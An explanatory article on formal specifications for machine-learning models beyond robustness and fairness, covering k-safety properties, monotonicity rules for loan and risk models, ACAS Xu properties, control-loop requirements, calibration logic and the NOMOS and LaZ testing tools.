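# Formal correctness requirements for machine-learning models beyond robustness and fairness

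## What a correctness requirement for a learned model is

A learned model is a function from inputs to outputs whose parameters a training algorithm has fitted to data. Neural networks and sets of decision trees are examples. A bank may use a learned model to decide on loan applications, and an engineer may use one to predict where the ground will shift in an earthquake. The people who rely on such a model expect certain things of it, for example that it never grants a loan to somebody without an income. Such an expectation, stated in ordinary words, is a requirement. A specification states the same requirement in a formal language, precisely enough for a program to check whether the model meets it.

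### Why a learned model comes without a specification

Most software starts from a description of what it should do. Kästner (2025), in *Machine Learning in Production*, gives the example of a function that returns the day after a given calendar date. The description determines the right output for every valid date, so a single wrong output is a bug, and nobody would accept a function that gets 99 percent of dates right. A function that looks for cancer in a radiology image has no such description. Developers train a model for that task because they cannot write the rules themselves, and they accept that some answers will be wrong.

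*Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) describes the same difficulty for a program that classifies pictures of animals. To prove the program correct, somebody would first have to define mathematically when a picture shows a dog, and anyone who could do that would probably not need a neural network. In the loan case, which is slightly different, the bank has records showing which past borrowers repaid. Training produces a function that follows the patterns in those records and extends them to applicants who do not closely resemble any past borrower. For most new applicants, nobody can state the right decision because nobody knows yet whether they would repay.

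Kästner concludes that developers should stop talking about the "correctness" of a model and ask whether it fits its purpose well enough. This is sound advice about the function as a whole, but people who cannot state the right output for every input can often still state a requirement that the outputs must meet. For example, a loan officer who doesn't know whether an applicant will repay can be quite sure that a lower income should not turn a refusal into an approval. Most specifications that matter for learned models are partial ones like this.

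### The parts of a specification

Consider a loan model f with three inputs: yearly income i, debt d, and the number n of late payments. Its output is either "grant" or "refuse". The requirement "no income, no loan" becomes:

for all d and n: if i = 0, then f(i, d, n) = refuse.

The precondition is the condition on the inputs, here i = 0, that determines when the specification applies. The postcondition is the condition that the output must then meet, here that it equals "refuse". *Specifying and Testing k-Safety Properties for Machine-Learning Models* (Christakis, Eniser and colleagues, 2022) adapted both terms from older methods for reasoning about programs. A counterexample is one or more concrete inputs that satisfy the precondition while the model's output breaks the postcondition. If f(0, 2000, 1) = grant, the applicant with no income, a debt of 2,000 and one late payment is a counterexample.

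The requirement that a lower income never reverses a refusal compares two applicants, x = (i, d, n) and x′ = (i′, d′, n′). The precondition is that i′ < i, d′ = d and n′ = n. The postcondition is that if f(x) = refuse, then f(x′) = refuse.

A model can easily break this rule by accident. Suppose the bank's records include a few students with incomes under 12,000, no debts and no late payments, who all repaid their loans and whose parents had guaranteed them. The guarantee is not one of the three inputs. A decision tree fitted to these records may grant loans to everyone with an income under 12,000 and no debts or late payments, but refuse people who differ only in earning 15,000. The applicants (15000, 0, 0) and (11000, 0, 0) then form a counterexample to the income rule. The same branch of the tree also grants a loan to (0, 0, 0), which violates "no income, no loan".

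### Accuracy and conformance

Accuracy is the fraction of predictions that are correct on a collected set of examples with known answers. A specification covers every input that satisfies its precondition, including inputs that are not in the data. In the invented case above, the students in the test data repaid, so the branch that breaks the income rule raises the measured accuracy.

Christakis and colleagues trained two models on GermanCredit, a public dataset of credit applicants: a neural network with 78% accuracy and a decision tree with 70%. They wrote ten rules for the models and ran 5,000 test cases per rule, repeating the procedure with ten random seeds. One rule was that a promotion at work should not make a person less likely to receive credit. The tests found an average of 47.9 distinct violations in the network and none in the tree. Another rule was that asking for a larger amount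 should not make a person more likely to get it. For this rule, the tests found no violations in the network and an average of 122.3 in the tree. Each model broke six of the ten rules, and its accuracy did not indicate which six.

Christakis and colleagues point out that even perfect accuracy does not guarantee that a model meets a correctness requirement. One reason is that real outcomes need not follow the rule. A borrower may have defaulted while a poorer one with the same debt and number of late payments repaid, and a model that reproduces both outcomes violates the income rule.

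An earthquake study gives firmer evidence because it used proofs rather than samples alone. In *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading*, Kumar (2026) examined models that predict whether ground will slide sideways when shaking liquefies the soil. The data covered 7,291 sites from the 2011 Christchurch earthquake. Kumar wrote four specifications, including one that stronger shaking must never lower the predicted risk. A model with 82.5% accuracy violated all four, while one that Kumar had constrained during training satisfied three and had 67.2% accuracy.

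Accuracy did not reveal these failures because the training data has few sites where they would show up. One specification concerns sites that had weak shaking and were far from any riverbank or similar open edge. Only four training sites fit that description, so a model can be wrong about all such sites and lose almost no accuracy. Low accuracy does not imply conformance either. Another constrained model had 69.3% accuracy and still violated specifications that combine several inputs. None of the 33 variants that Kumar compared met all four specifications with more than 80% accuracy. That result comes from one dataset with four inputs, so it does not show that conformance must reduce accuracy elsewhere.

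However, a model can conform to its requirements and still be of little use. A model that refuses everybody, for example, satisfies both loan rules. Christakis and colleagues saw something similar in their experiments on tabular data, where tests found no violations of six rules. In four of those cases, the input in question almost never affected the output, so the models satisfied the rule trivially.

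### Robustness and fairness

Robustness is the requirement that small changes to an input do not change the output much. For an image classifier, it typically means that slightly changing some pixels does not change the label.

Fairness requirements concern how a model treats people who differ in a protected attribute such as race or sex. One such requirement is that a loan model make the same decision for two applicants who differ only in sex.

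Research on proving properties of learned models has concentrated on a narrow set, above all robustness around given inputs, according to *The CAISAR Platform* (2025), which describes a tool for specifying and verifying models. This is partly because the failures were alarming and easy to show. Researchers published many examples of tiny changes that could fool neural networks, and the harm in a misread street sign or a racially biased prediction of reoffending is obvious. Fairness can also be a legal duty, as *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (2023) notes. Convenience is arguably another reason. A researcher needs little more than a measure of distance between inputs to state a robustness requirement, so the same formula works for street signs and handwritten digits, whereas the rule about income and refusals has to come from someone who knows about lending.

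### Rules about one run and rules about several

Robustness and fairness mostly follow the same logic as other requirements. Sorting requirements by how much evidence it takes to show a violation helps explain why. The vocabulary for this comes from computer security. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2008) describes a system by the set of all its possible runs, where a run (the paper's term is "trace") is the sequence of states the system passes through. An ordinary property is a set of acceptable runs, and a system satisfies it if every one of its runs belongs to the set.

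A safety property rules out some "bad thing". Any violation occurs within finitely many steps, and nothing that happens later can undo it. "The system never writes to the network after reading a file" is a safety property because once the system makes such a write, the violation is permanent.

Some security policies do not fit this pattern. One requires that the commands of users with high clearance have no effect on what users with low clearance can observe. A run cannot be judged acceptable or unacceptable by itself under this policy, because the judgment depends on what the system does when those commands are absent. Clarkson and Schneider therefore defined a hyperproperty as a set of sets of runs. Each set of runs represents an acceptable system, and a system satisfies the hyperproperty if its own set of runs is one of them. A k-safety property is a hyperproperty whose every violation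 can be demonstrated with at most k runs.

For a model that computes one output and stops, a run is an input paired with its output. A specification is then a k-safety property if, for every model that violates it, at most k input-output pairs are enough to prove the violation, whatever the model does on other inputs. When k = 1, this is an ordinary safety property.

"No income, no loan" is a 1-safety property, because a single run in which an applicant with no income gets a loan shows that the model violates it. The income rule is a 2-safety property, and Christakis and colleagues use this contrast to introduce the idea. A single run cannot show that a model violates the income rule, because a model that gives every applicant the same decision could produce that run and still satisfy the rule. For example, if an applicant with an income of 11,000 gets a loan, the model might approve everyone.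 Showing a violation takes two runs, one ending in approval and the other in refusal, for applicants who differ only in income.

The number k also matters for checking. In an expanded version of the paper, Clarkson and Schneider (2009) proved that any k-safety property of a system can be turned into an ordinary safety property of k copies of the system running side by side, a construction known as self-composition.

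Many robustness and fairness requirements are also 2-safety properties. The table compares three requirements for the loan model, with sex added as a fourth input for the fairness requirement.

| Requirement | Precondition on applicants x and x′ | Postcondition on the decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Income rule | x′ has a lower income, all else equal | if x gets a refusal, so does x′ |
| Fairness between the sexes | x and x′ differ at most in sex | both decisions are the same |
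| Robustness everywhere | x and x′ differ by at most a small amount ε | both decisions are the same |

Bollig writes fairness and robustness in this way, as formulas over two inputs. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) classifies robustness over all inputs as a 2-safety property, so a counterexample is a pair of runs. *CertiFair* (2022), a framework for certifying that networks treat similar people alike, explains that such a requirement can't be judged from individual inputs.

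There are exceptions on both sides. Most work on robustness concerns a single reference input, such as a photograph whose label is already known. One nearby image that the model labels differently refutes the requirement, so this local form is a rule about single runs. Some fairness requirements are not k-safety for any k. One example is that the shares of men and women who receive loans may differ by at most five percentage points. If the shares refer to a continuous distribution of applicants, no finite collection of decisions can change them or prove a violation. Clarkson and Schneider describe a similar case, a limit on a system's mean response time over all runs, where enough quick responses can always offset the slow ones already seen.

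Robustness and fairness differ from the other requirements in what people demand of the model. In the table, the fairness and robustness rules require the decision to stay the same, while the income rule allows it to change in only one direction. All three rules have the same logical form, and a method that handles pairs of runs can in principle handle all of them.

### Testing and proof

Testing runs the model on chosen inputs and checks whether the outputs satisfy the postcondition. A single output that breaks it proves that the model violates the requirement. If every output passes, the model may still fail on inputs that weren't tested. Edsger Dijkstra wrote in *Structured programming* that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence, since a program has far too many possible inputs to test them all. The zeros in the GermanCredit experiment mean that the tests found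 no case in which a promotion hurt an applicant under the decision tree, but such cases may still exist.

The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* discusses an exception to Dijkstra's rule. If the number of possible inputs is finite, testing all of them is a proof. Suppose the loan model accepts incomes up to 200,000 and debts up to 100,000, both in whole dollars, and up to 20 late payments. For "no income, no loan", only debt and late payments vary, which leaves about 2.1 million applicants. A computer that evaluates a million applicants per second can test them all in about two seconds, which either proves the rule or finds a counterexample. The income rule involves all 420 billion possible applicants and would take about five days to test. With one more input of a hundred possible values, it would take about sixteen months.

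A proof avoids this growth by using the structure of the model, and a program that attempts such proofs is called a verifier. Kumar translated each model into a logical formula, added the negation of a specification, and gave the result to a solver. For "no income, no loan", the solver would look for values of d and n for which f(0, d, n) = grant. Any such values are a counterexample. If the solver proves that none exist, the specification holds for the whole range of inputs, including regions where the bank has never had an applicant.

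A proof shows only that a program meets the specification someone wrote for it. Kästner separates verification, which checks a program against its specification, from validation, which checks whether the specification meets the users' needs. A program that provably returns the next day in the Gregorian calendar is useless to a customer who wanted the Hebrew calendar. Under one of Kumar's specifications, a model must not predict a slide wherever the groundwater is deeper than five metres. Kumar chose that threshold for Christchurch and advises engineers elsewhere to set their own.

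## The kinds of requirement users state

Kumar's rule about deep groundwater applies to one site at a time, while the income rule compares two applicants. Users also state requirements that compare two versions of a model, cover its behavior over time, or describe its outputs across a whole population. These kinds differ in what evidence shows a violation and in who knows enough to write them.

### Rules on single inputs

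The simplest requirements have the form

for all x: if P(x), then Q(x, f(x)),

where P is the precondition and Q the postcondition. Well-known examples concern ACAS Xu, a system that helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. It issues one of five advisories: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, checked ten properties of 45 neural networks built for this system. There is one network for each combination of the previous advisory and one of nine values for the time until the two aircraft are no longer vertically separated.

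Each network has five inputs: the distance ρ to the other aircraft in feet, the direction θ in which it lies, its heading ψ relative to the own aircraft, and the speeds v_own and v_int of the own and the other aircraft in feet per second. Angles are in radians. The network outputs a score for every advisory, and the system issues the one with the lowest score. Two of the properties are:

φ1: if ρ ≥ 55947.691, v_own ≥ 1145 and v_int ≤ 60, then the score of "clear of conflict" is at most 1500.

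φ3: if 1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960, then "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score.

Under φ1, the score of "clear of conflict" must stay below a fixed bound when the other aircraft is more than ten miles away and much slower. Under φ3, the network must not output "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is about a third of a mile ahead and flying straight at it.

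Katz and colleagues proved φ3 for all 42 networks it applied to. They proved φ1 for 41 of the 45 networks, taking about 2.7 hours per proof on average, and ran out of time on the other four. Proofs can now be much faster. The results of *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) include an ACAS Xu instance that six tools each proved in under 19 seconds.

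Two of the failures show why it takes a domain expert to decide whether a counterexample calls for changing the rule or the network. Property φ2 has the same precondition as φ1 and forbids "clear of conflict" from having the worst score. Katz and colleagues found counterexamples in 35 of 36 networks, but these turned out to be acceptable. The networks strongly favour repeating the previous advisory, so they may keep advising a turn even when the other aircraft is far away. Property φ8 has a compound postcondition, requiring the network to output either "clear of conflict" or "weak left" when the vertical separation is large and the previous advisory was "weak left". The counterexample disagreed with the lookup table that the networks were meant to replace, and the remedy was to retrain the network.

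A single run of the model is enough to show a violation of any rule of this kind. Such rules can come from experts, laws (no loans to minors), or business policies (no loan above five times the applicant's yearly income).

### Monotonicity in one input

The income rule is an example of monotonicity. Chen and Ye (2023), in *How to Address Monotonicity for Model Risk Management?*, call a function f individually monotonic in an input u if

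f(u, z) ≤ f(u′, z) whenever u ≤ u′, for all values z of the other inputs.

In the credit-scoring example, f is the predicted probability of default and u is the number of overdue payments. One more overdue payment, with everything else unchanged, must never lower the predicted risk. Higher income, with everything else unchanged, must never raise it. If f has a derivative, the requirement for overdue payments amounts to ∂f/∂u ≥ 0 at every input.

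Many loan models output a score, which the bank turns into a decision with a cut-off. Suppose that safer applicants get higher scores s(x) and that the bank grants a loan exactly when s(x) ≥ t. If the score never falls as income rises, the decisions satisfy the income rule. If the bank refuses an applicant x, then s(x) < t. An applicant x′ who differs only in having a lower income has s(x′) ≤ s(x) < t, so the bank refuses x′ too.

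The converse fails. Let the cut-off be 0.50, and let three applicants who differ only in income have these scores:

| Income | Score | Decision at 0.50 | Decision at 0.58 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 0.30 | refuse | refuse |
| 30,000 | 0.60 | grant | grant |
| 40,000 | 0.55 | grant | refuse |

At a cut-off of 0.50, the decisions obey the income rule even though the score dips. If the bank raises the cut-off to 0.58, they break it. Any dip breaks the rule at some cut-off, because some cut-off always lies between the two scores. A score is therefore monotone exactly when its decisions are monotone at every cut-off. A bank that expects to move its cut-off, or that also uses the score to set interest rates, should state the requirement for the score. This reasoning applies when everyone faces the same cut-off. If people with higher incomes need a higher score, a monotone score can still produce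 decisions that break the rule.

Showing that a model violates this kind of requirement takes two runs, whose outputs are then compared. The requirement usually comes from someone who knows the field, such as a loan officer, or from physics, as with Kumar's rule that stronger shaking must never lower the predicted risk.

Checking some related expectations takes more runs of the model. Chen and Ye describe diminishing effects, where each further overdue payment adds less to the risk than the one before. If f(n) is the predicted risk with n overdue payments and the other inputs fixed, part of this requirement is f(n + 2) − f(n + 1) ≤ f(n + 1) − f(n). Showing a violation takes three runs, because any two values fit some function whose increases shrink.

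### Pairwise monotonicity

A lender may also expect one input to count for more than another. Let a be the number of payments an applicant has made 90 or more days late, let b be the number made 30 to 89 days late, and let f(a, b, z) be the predicted probability of default. Chen and Ye distinguish two versions of the requirement that a counts for more:

- Strong pairwise monotonicity: f(a, b + c, z) ≤ f(a + c, b, z) for all a, b and z and every c > 0.
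- Weak pairwise monotonicity: the same inequality, but only where a = b.

They also require individual monotonicity in both inputs. The strong version means that, whatever an applicant's history, another 90-day delay is at least as bad as another 30-day delay. If a and b both start at m, the weak version becomes f(m, m + c, z) ≤ f(m + c, m, z). This compares two applicants who have the same pair of counts in opposite order, and the one with more 90-day delays must not get the lower risk.

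A small example from Chen and Ye shows the difference. They set the boundary between short and long delays at 60 days. The additive model adds a separate contribution for each of the two counts.

| 90-day delays (a) | 30-day delays (b) | True risk | Additive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

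The additive model satisfies the weak version on these histories, since 0.20 ≤ 0.30 and 0.30 ≤ 0.40, but it violates the strong version. For somebody with one 90-day delay, a second 90-day delay raises the predicted risk to 0.40, while a 30-day delay raises it to 0.50. A borrower with one delay of each kind could therefore lower their predicted risk by leaving the shorter one unpaid until it reached 90 days. If the training data contains nobody with one delay of each kind, the additive model fits it perfectly. Chen and Ye add that the problem may never appear in the data, because borrowers who understand the scoring will avoid that combination.

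The strong version is sometimes inappropriate. Suppose a counts late payments in the last two years and b counts older ones. Recent behaviour should matter more, but a lender may learn less from a sixth recent late payment than from a first older one. Chen and Ye therefore ask only for the weak version here. The strong version can also be very restrictive. In an additive model, it requires the effect of a to be at least as steep at its flattest point as the effect of b is at its steepest. Chen and Ye prove that if the effect of a levels off completely anywhere, b can have no effect. The two versions are equivalent for yes-or-no inputs.

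Showing a violation takes two runs of the model, one for each way of adding c, and doesn't require a run on the starting history (a, b). Somebody who can rank the two inputs has to state the requirement. Sometimes the law already ranks them. For example, Chen and Ye require a model that predicts reoffending to count a felony more heavily than a misdemeanour.

### Relations under other transformations

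Other requirements relate inputs that differ in several features at once. If T transforms an input and S is the matching change to the output, the form is

for all x: f(T(x)) = S(f(x)).

Often S leaves the output unchanged. *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, a 2018 survey by Seshia, Desai and colleagues, calls this case semantic invariance and gives the example of a network that must detect a car in a picture wherever the car is and however large it appears. For joint loan applications, a bank could require that the order of the two borrowers not affect the output: f(i₁, d₁, i₂, d₂) = f(i₂, d₂, i₁, d₁), where i and d are each person's income and debt. In other cases S changes the output. For example, if an encounter between two aircraft is mirrored, "strong left" should become "strong right".

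A less obvious transformation changes how a bank records the same facts. In *Why Groups Matter*, Chen, Chen and Ye (2024) consider a bank that counts overdue payments in two groups, with s for those under three months overdue and l for the rest. The bank could instead record l and the total, t = s + l. A model that calculates risk from s + 2l would then use t + l, and every applicant's risk would stay the same. Chen and colleagues require explanations of the score to give overdue payments, as a group, the same share of the credit or blame under both ways of recording them.

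How delays are recorded also affects what "all else equal" means, so anyone who writes a monotonicity rule has to know how the inputs are related. If the inputs are s and l, raising l adds a long delay to the applicant's history, but if they are t and l, raising l while t stays fixed turns a short delay into a long one. Monotonicity in l with inputs t and l is therefore the same requirement as strong pairwise monotonicity of l over s with inputs s and l.

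Two runs of the model, one on x and one on T(x), are enough to show a violation. Anyone who knows that the two inputs describe the same situation, or how the situations correspond, can state the requirement. In the aircraft example, this knowledge comes from geometry.

### Relations between two models

When a bank replaces its loan model, it may want the new one to behave almost like the old one. For a score, the requirement is

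for all x in X: |f_old(x) − f_new(x)| ≤ δ,

where X is the set of inputs that matter. *The CAISAR Platform* gives a specification of this kind for two networks with five inputs between 0 and 1, whose first outputs may differ by at most 0.125. Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, call nearly the same requirement ε-equivalence. For classifiers they also describe Top-1 equivalence, which requires both networks to give every input in X the same class.

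Neither requirement implies the other. With a cut-off of 0.50, scores of 0.49 and 0.51 are close but lead to different decisions, while scores of 0.55 and 0.95 are far apart but lead to the same one. However, if the old and new scores differ by at most δ, only applicants whose old score was within δ of the cut-off can receive a different decision from the new model.

Engineers who prune a network, removing connections to make it smaller or faster, need a guarantee that the pruned network still agrees with the original. Teuber and colleagues tested their method on pruned networks that classify sprays of particles for CERN's Large Hadron Collider. They also proposed requiring the two networks to agree only where the classification confidence is high, which is easier to prove over large regions of inputs.

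Running both models once on the same input is enough to show a violation. The old model serves as the specification, so nobody has to know the right output. Any organisation that has already validated a model can therefore write this requirement easily, but the requirement also preserves the old model's mistakes. A new loan model may fail the comparison because it corrects the old model's violation of the income rule.

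### Requirements over time

In a control loop, a model's output affects its next input. None of the ten ACAS Xu properties covers what happens after a network issues an advisory, so networks that satisfy them all could still guide two aircraft into a collision. Katz and colleagues did not verify that following the advisories avoids collisions, and left that to future work.

Seshia and colleagues recommend starting from the behaviour of the whole system. For a car with automatic braking, they write

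G [moving ⇒ dist(car, obstacle) > Δ],

where G means "at all times". If the car is moving, it must be farther than Δ from any obstacle. The formula doesn't mention the camera images that the network receives, so nobody has to define what an obstacle looks like.

The 2026 ARCH competition, in which research groups try to verify systems with neural network controllers, included a similar requirement for cruise control. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe a network that sets a car's acceleration every tenth of a second. At the start, the car travels at 30 to 30.2 metres per second, and the car ahead is 79 to 100 metres away and slightly faster. The car ahead then suddenly slows down. The requirement is

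for all times t from 0 to 5 seconds: D(t) ≥ 10 + 1.4 · v(t),

where D is the distance between the cars and v is the speed of the car behind. At 30 metres per second, the gap must be at least 52 metres.

All four tools in the competition proved this, each in under four seconds, but immrax modeled the network as reacting continuously rather than every tenth of a second. This choice can change the result. In a benchmark where a network balances a pendulum, the other three tools proved the requirement for a controller that reacts in steps, while immrax found a violation for one that reacts continuously. A proof about a loop therefore depends on the timing and the equations of motion as well as the network.

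One run of the whole control loop is enough to show a violation, even though the cruise-control network computes about fifty outputs during that run. One run is also enough for requirements with a deadline, such as reaching a goal within ten seconds. Without a deadline, no finite run can refute "the robot eventually reaches the goal", since the robot might still get there later. The equations for such requirements come from physics, and the margins from safety engineers or traffic law.

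### Requirements on a population

Some requirements concern how often something happens. A model that predicts default is calibrated if

P(default | f(X) = p) = p for every predicted probability p,

where X is an applicant drawn at random from the population. Among the people to whom the model assigns a risk of 10 percent, one in ten should default. A bank that sets interest rates by predicted risk has a business reason to require this. Calibration also matters for the confidence-based comparison of two networks, which is only as useful as the confidence values.

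No fixed number of runs can show that a model violates calibration, and the same is true of the limit on the gap between men's and women's shares of loans. Checking calibration also requires real outcomes, because the model's outputs don't reveal who repaid. Many outcomes together can make calibration very implausible, but that is statistical evidence rather than a counterexample.

Kawamoto (2020), in *An Epistemic Approach to the Formal Specification of Statistical Machine Learning*, developed a logic for statements of this sort. Logicians often judge whether a formula is true relative to a "possible world". In Kawamoto's logic, each possible world is a dataset. Let ψ mean "the model predicts default" and h mean "the applicant defaults". Both are statements about one record. Two operators turn them into statements about a dataset:

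- P_I ψ is true if the proportion of records that satisfy ψ lies in the interval I.
- ψ ⊃ φ is true if φ holds in the part of the dataset where ψ is true.

Three common measures then become short formulas:

| Measure | Formula | Plain reading |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | ψ ⊃ P_I h | the share of predicted defaults that really occur is in I |
| Recall | h ⊃ P_I ψ | the share of real defaults that the model predicts is in I |
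| Accuracy | P_I (ψ ↔ h) | the share of correct predictions is in I |

Suppose 60 of 1,000 past applicants defaulted, and the model predicts default for 100 people, including 45 of those 60. Its accuracy is 93 percent and its recall 75 percent, but its precision is only 45 percent. If the bank requires a precision of at least 50 percent (I = [0.5, 1]), the model fails. The operators can also express approximate calibration. For example, "predicted risk between 10 and 12 percent ⊃ P_[0.10, 0.12] h" requires that 10 to 12 percent of the people in that band default.

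The logic gets its name from a third operator, K, which logicians use for knowledge. K φ is true if φ holds in every dataset that a given relation connects to the current one. Kawamoto uses it for robustness, where the connected datasets are those an adversary could produce by altering inputs. Nobody knows how likely each alteration is, so φ has to hold for all of them. A program can check a formula without K in time proportional to the size of the dataset, but a formula with K may involve far too many datasets to test. Kawamoto offers the logic as a way to state and compare requirements and leaves methods for checking them to later work.

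### Seshia's classification

Seshia and colleagues classify properties both by meaning and by whether a single run can show a violation. Their categories by meaning overlap and only partly match the kinds described above.

| Kind of requirement | Runs that show a violation | Category in Seshia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Rule on single inputs | 1 | input-output relation |
| Monotonicity, individual or pairwise | 2 | monotonicity |
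| Relation under another transformation | 2 | semantic invariance, if the output stays the same |
| Relation between two models | 1 of each model | none |
| Safety or deadline in a control loop | 1 of the whole loop | system-level specification |
| Calibration | no fixed number | none |

The monotonicity category includes pairwise monotonicity because its definition allows any partial order on the inputs, meaning any consistent ranking that may leave some pairs unranked. For example, if a lender ranks an applicant with an extra 90-day delay as riskier than one with an extra 30-day delay, the general definition yields the pairwise rule.

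Robustness and fairness each have their own category in the survey, although each category includes requirements with different logical forms. Seshia and colleagues also include specifications that do not describe a model's behaviour, such as those for what a set of tests must cover and those for the training algorithm. Their list is therefore more useful for planning the development of a whole system, while the number of runs is a better guide to checking a particular requirement.

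In *Formal Specification for Machine Learning Systems*, Seshia (2021) later classified the properties along four dimensions: whether they concern a system or a component, whether they are properties of single runs or hyperproperties, whether they are Boolean or quantitative, and what purpose they serve. Boolean requirements suit proof tools because they are either met or violated. Quantitative requirements measure how well a model does, and an optimiser can improve that number step by step during training. The same expectation can often be written in either form. For the loan score, the Boolean version of the income rule requires that the score never rise when only income falls, and the quantitative version measures the largest such rise.

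## Testing requirements that compare several runs of a model

A tester can check the income rule without knowing which applicants will repay. The tester takes an applicant whom the model refuses, lowers the income, and sees whether the model still refuses. Software engineers call this technique metamorphic testing, which T. Y. Chen, S. C. Cheung and S. M. Yiu proposed in 1998. The tester changes an input so that the new output should have a known relation to the old one, runs the program on both inputs, and checks whether the relation holds.

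*Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (2025) uses a program that computes factorials to illustrate a requirement that compares several runs. If the program returns r for n, it should return r · (n + 1) for n + 1. A tester can check this for n = 50 without knowing the factorial of 50. However, a program that returns 0 for every number also passes.

A k-safety property can be turned into a metamorphic test because its precondition relates the inputs to each other and its postcondition relates the outputs. In practice, researchers have applied metamorphic testing to a narrow range of requirements. *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models* (2025), a review of tests for models that process program code, found that most existing work evaluates robustness.

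### The income rule in NOMOS

Christakis and colleagues built NOMOS (Greek for "law") to test k-safety properties of any kind. It consists of a specification language and a tool that turns each specification into a test program. One of their specifications concerns a model that predicts reoffending: if a person's number of felonies rises, the predicted risk must not fall. Adapted to loans, it becomes the income rule:

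```
input x1;
var income := getFeat(x1, 1);
var lower := income - randInt(1, 10000);
var x2 := setFeat(x1, 1, lower);
requires 0 <= lower;
output d1;
output d2;
{
  # the model returns 0 to refuse a loan and 1 to grant it
  d1 = predict(x1)
  d2 = predict(x2)
}
ensures d2 <= d1;
```

The `input` line declares an applicant, x1, whom the test program will supply. The `var` lines construct a second applicant: `income` is the first feature of x1, `lower` is that income minus a random amount between 1 and 10,000, and x2 is a copy of x1 with the lower income. The `requires` line restricts the inputs to those where the new income is not negative. The `output` lines name the two decisions, and the block in braces is ordinary Python code that runs the model on both applicants. The `ensures` line states the postcondition, `d2 <= d1`. Since 0 stands for a refusal and 1 for a loan, it fails only if the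 model refuses x1 and grants x2 a loan.

The income rule's precondition does not appear after `requires` because the `var` lines build x2 to satisfy it. This saves a lot of work, since a program that drew two applicants at random would have to discard almost every pair to keep only those that differ in income alone.

Users can import their own functions, such as one that blurs an image, to handle other kinds of data. A specification for a model that rates hotel reviews draws two reviews and adds the complaints from one to those in the other. The model must not rate the extended review more positively than the original. This specification has two `input` lines, but the requirement is still a 2-safety property because the model runs only on the original review and the extended one.

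### From specification to test program

NOMOS translates a specification into a Python program that is five to six times as long. For the income rule, the program would repeat these steps until it had used up a number of tests set by the user:

1. Draw an applicant at random from a source such as the test data, for example x1 = (15000, 0, 0), with an income of 15,000, no debt and no late payments.
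2. Transform the input. If the random amount is 4,000, then x2 = (11000, 0, 0).
3. Check the precondition. Here 0 ≤ 11000 holds. If it did not, the program would discard the pair and draw again, without counting this as a test.
4. Run the model on both applicants. The decision tree fitted to the records with the students refuses x1 and grants x2 a loan, so d1 = 0 and d2 = 1.
5. Check the postcondition. Since 1 ≤ 0 is false, the program records a violation.
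6. Remove duplicates. The program computes a short code, or hash, from the random choices behind each violation, and treats two violations with the same code as one.

In this example, the program randomly chooses the applicant and the amount to subtract. If it later chooses the same applicant and subtracts 4,500 instead, it counts a second violation, even though the same branch of the tree caused both. The number of violations is therefore the number of failing pairs the program found, and a model with 100 violations may have only one fault.

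### A requirement with twenty runs

LunarLander is a simple computer game in which a spacecraft must land on uneven ground. A learned model, called a policy, chooses when to fire the engines. Lowering the ground gives the craft more time, so a policy should land at least as reliably as before. A single game isn't enough to test this because the engines fire with some randomness, so the same policy can land in one game and crash in the next.

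The specification for this requirement has the policy play ten games from an initial state s1 and ten from s2, an easier state with lower ground. Each game from s1 is paired with one from s2 that uses the same random seed, a number that fixes the sequence of chance events, so bad luck can't make the easier game harder. If o1 and o2 are the numbers of successful landings from s1 and s2, the postcondition is o1 ≤ o2. Christakis and colleagues call this a 20-safety property because one test takes 20 games. They count each game as one run, although the policy chooses an action at every step.

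A test can prove a violation before all its games are played. *Lazy Testing of Machine-Learning Models* (Isychev, Wüstholz and Christakis, 2025) gives the example of a test that has reached its sixteenth game. The policy has landed six times from s1 and twice from s2, with three games from s2 still to play. It can therefore land at most five times from s2, so the remaining five games of the test cannot change the result. More generally, eleven games suffice if each is either a landing from s1 or a crash from s2. With w such landings and 11 − w crashes, o1 is at least w, while o2 is at most 10 − (11 − w) = w − 1.

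The tool LaZ extends NOMOS by skipping runs that can no longer affect a test's result. Before each run, it calculates the range of values each output could still take and checks whether the postcondition is already certain to hold or fail. In the income rule, if the model grants x1 a loan, then d1 = 1 and `d2 <= d1` holds whatever the model decides about x2. If the model runs on x2 first and refuses the loan, the run on x1 is unnecessary. The faster order depends on how often the model refuses loans, so LaZ tries both orders on a tenth of the tests and keeps the faster one.

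Running the model takes most of the testing time. For neural networks other than game policies, Christakis and colleagues measured 5 to 20 minutes per 5,000 tests, with at least 93 percent of that time spent running the model. LaZ found as many violations as NOMOS and completed a median of 33 percent more tests per second across 32 specifications. It was slower on only one, by 2 percent. On the German credit models, it skipped about a third of all runs.

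Other researchers have changed what counts as a violation or where the requirements come from. *Automatically Testing Functional Properties of Code Translation Models* (2023) extends NOMOS to models that translate code between programming languages. Such a model can return N candidate translations for each input, which gives N^k combinations of outputs for a k-safety property. The extended tool reports a violation only if all N^k combinations break the postcondition. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the safety claims in a model's documentation to determine both the test prompts and whether the model should refuse them.

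### What the tests found

In the 2022 version of their paper, Christakis and colleagues tested 30 properties on models for six datasets, with 5,000 tests per property and ten random seeds. For 24 of the 30 properties, at least one model had violations. The version published at the IJCAI conference in 2023 adds two properties for a simulated walking robot, whose policy violated both. This brings the total to 26 violated properties out of 32, on seven datasets. They also replaced the network that reads handwritten digits, and the average number of violations for its one property fell from 22.4 to 15.6.

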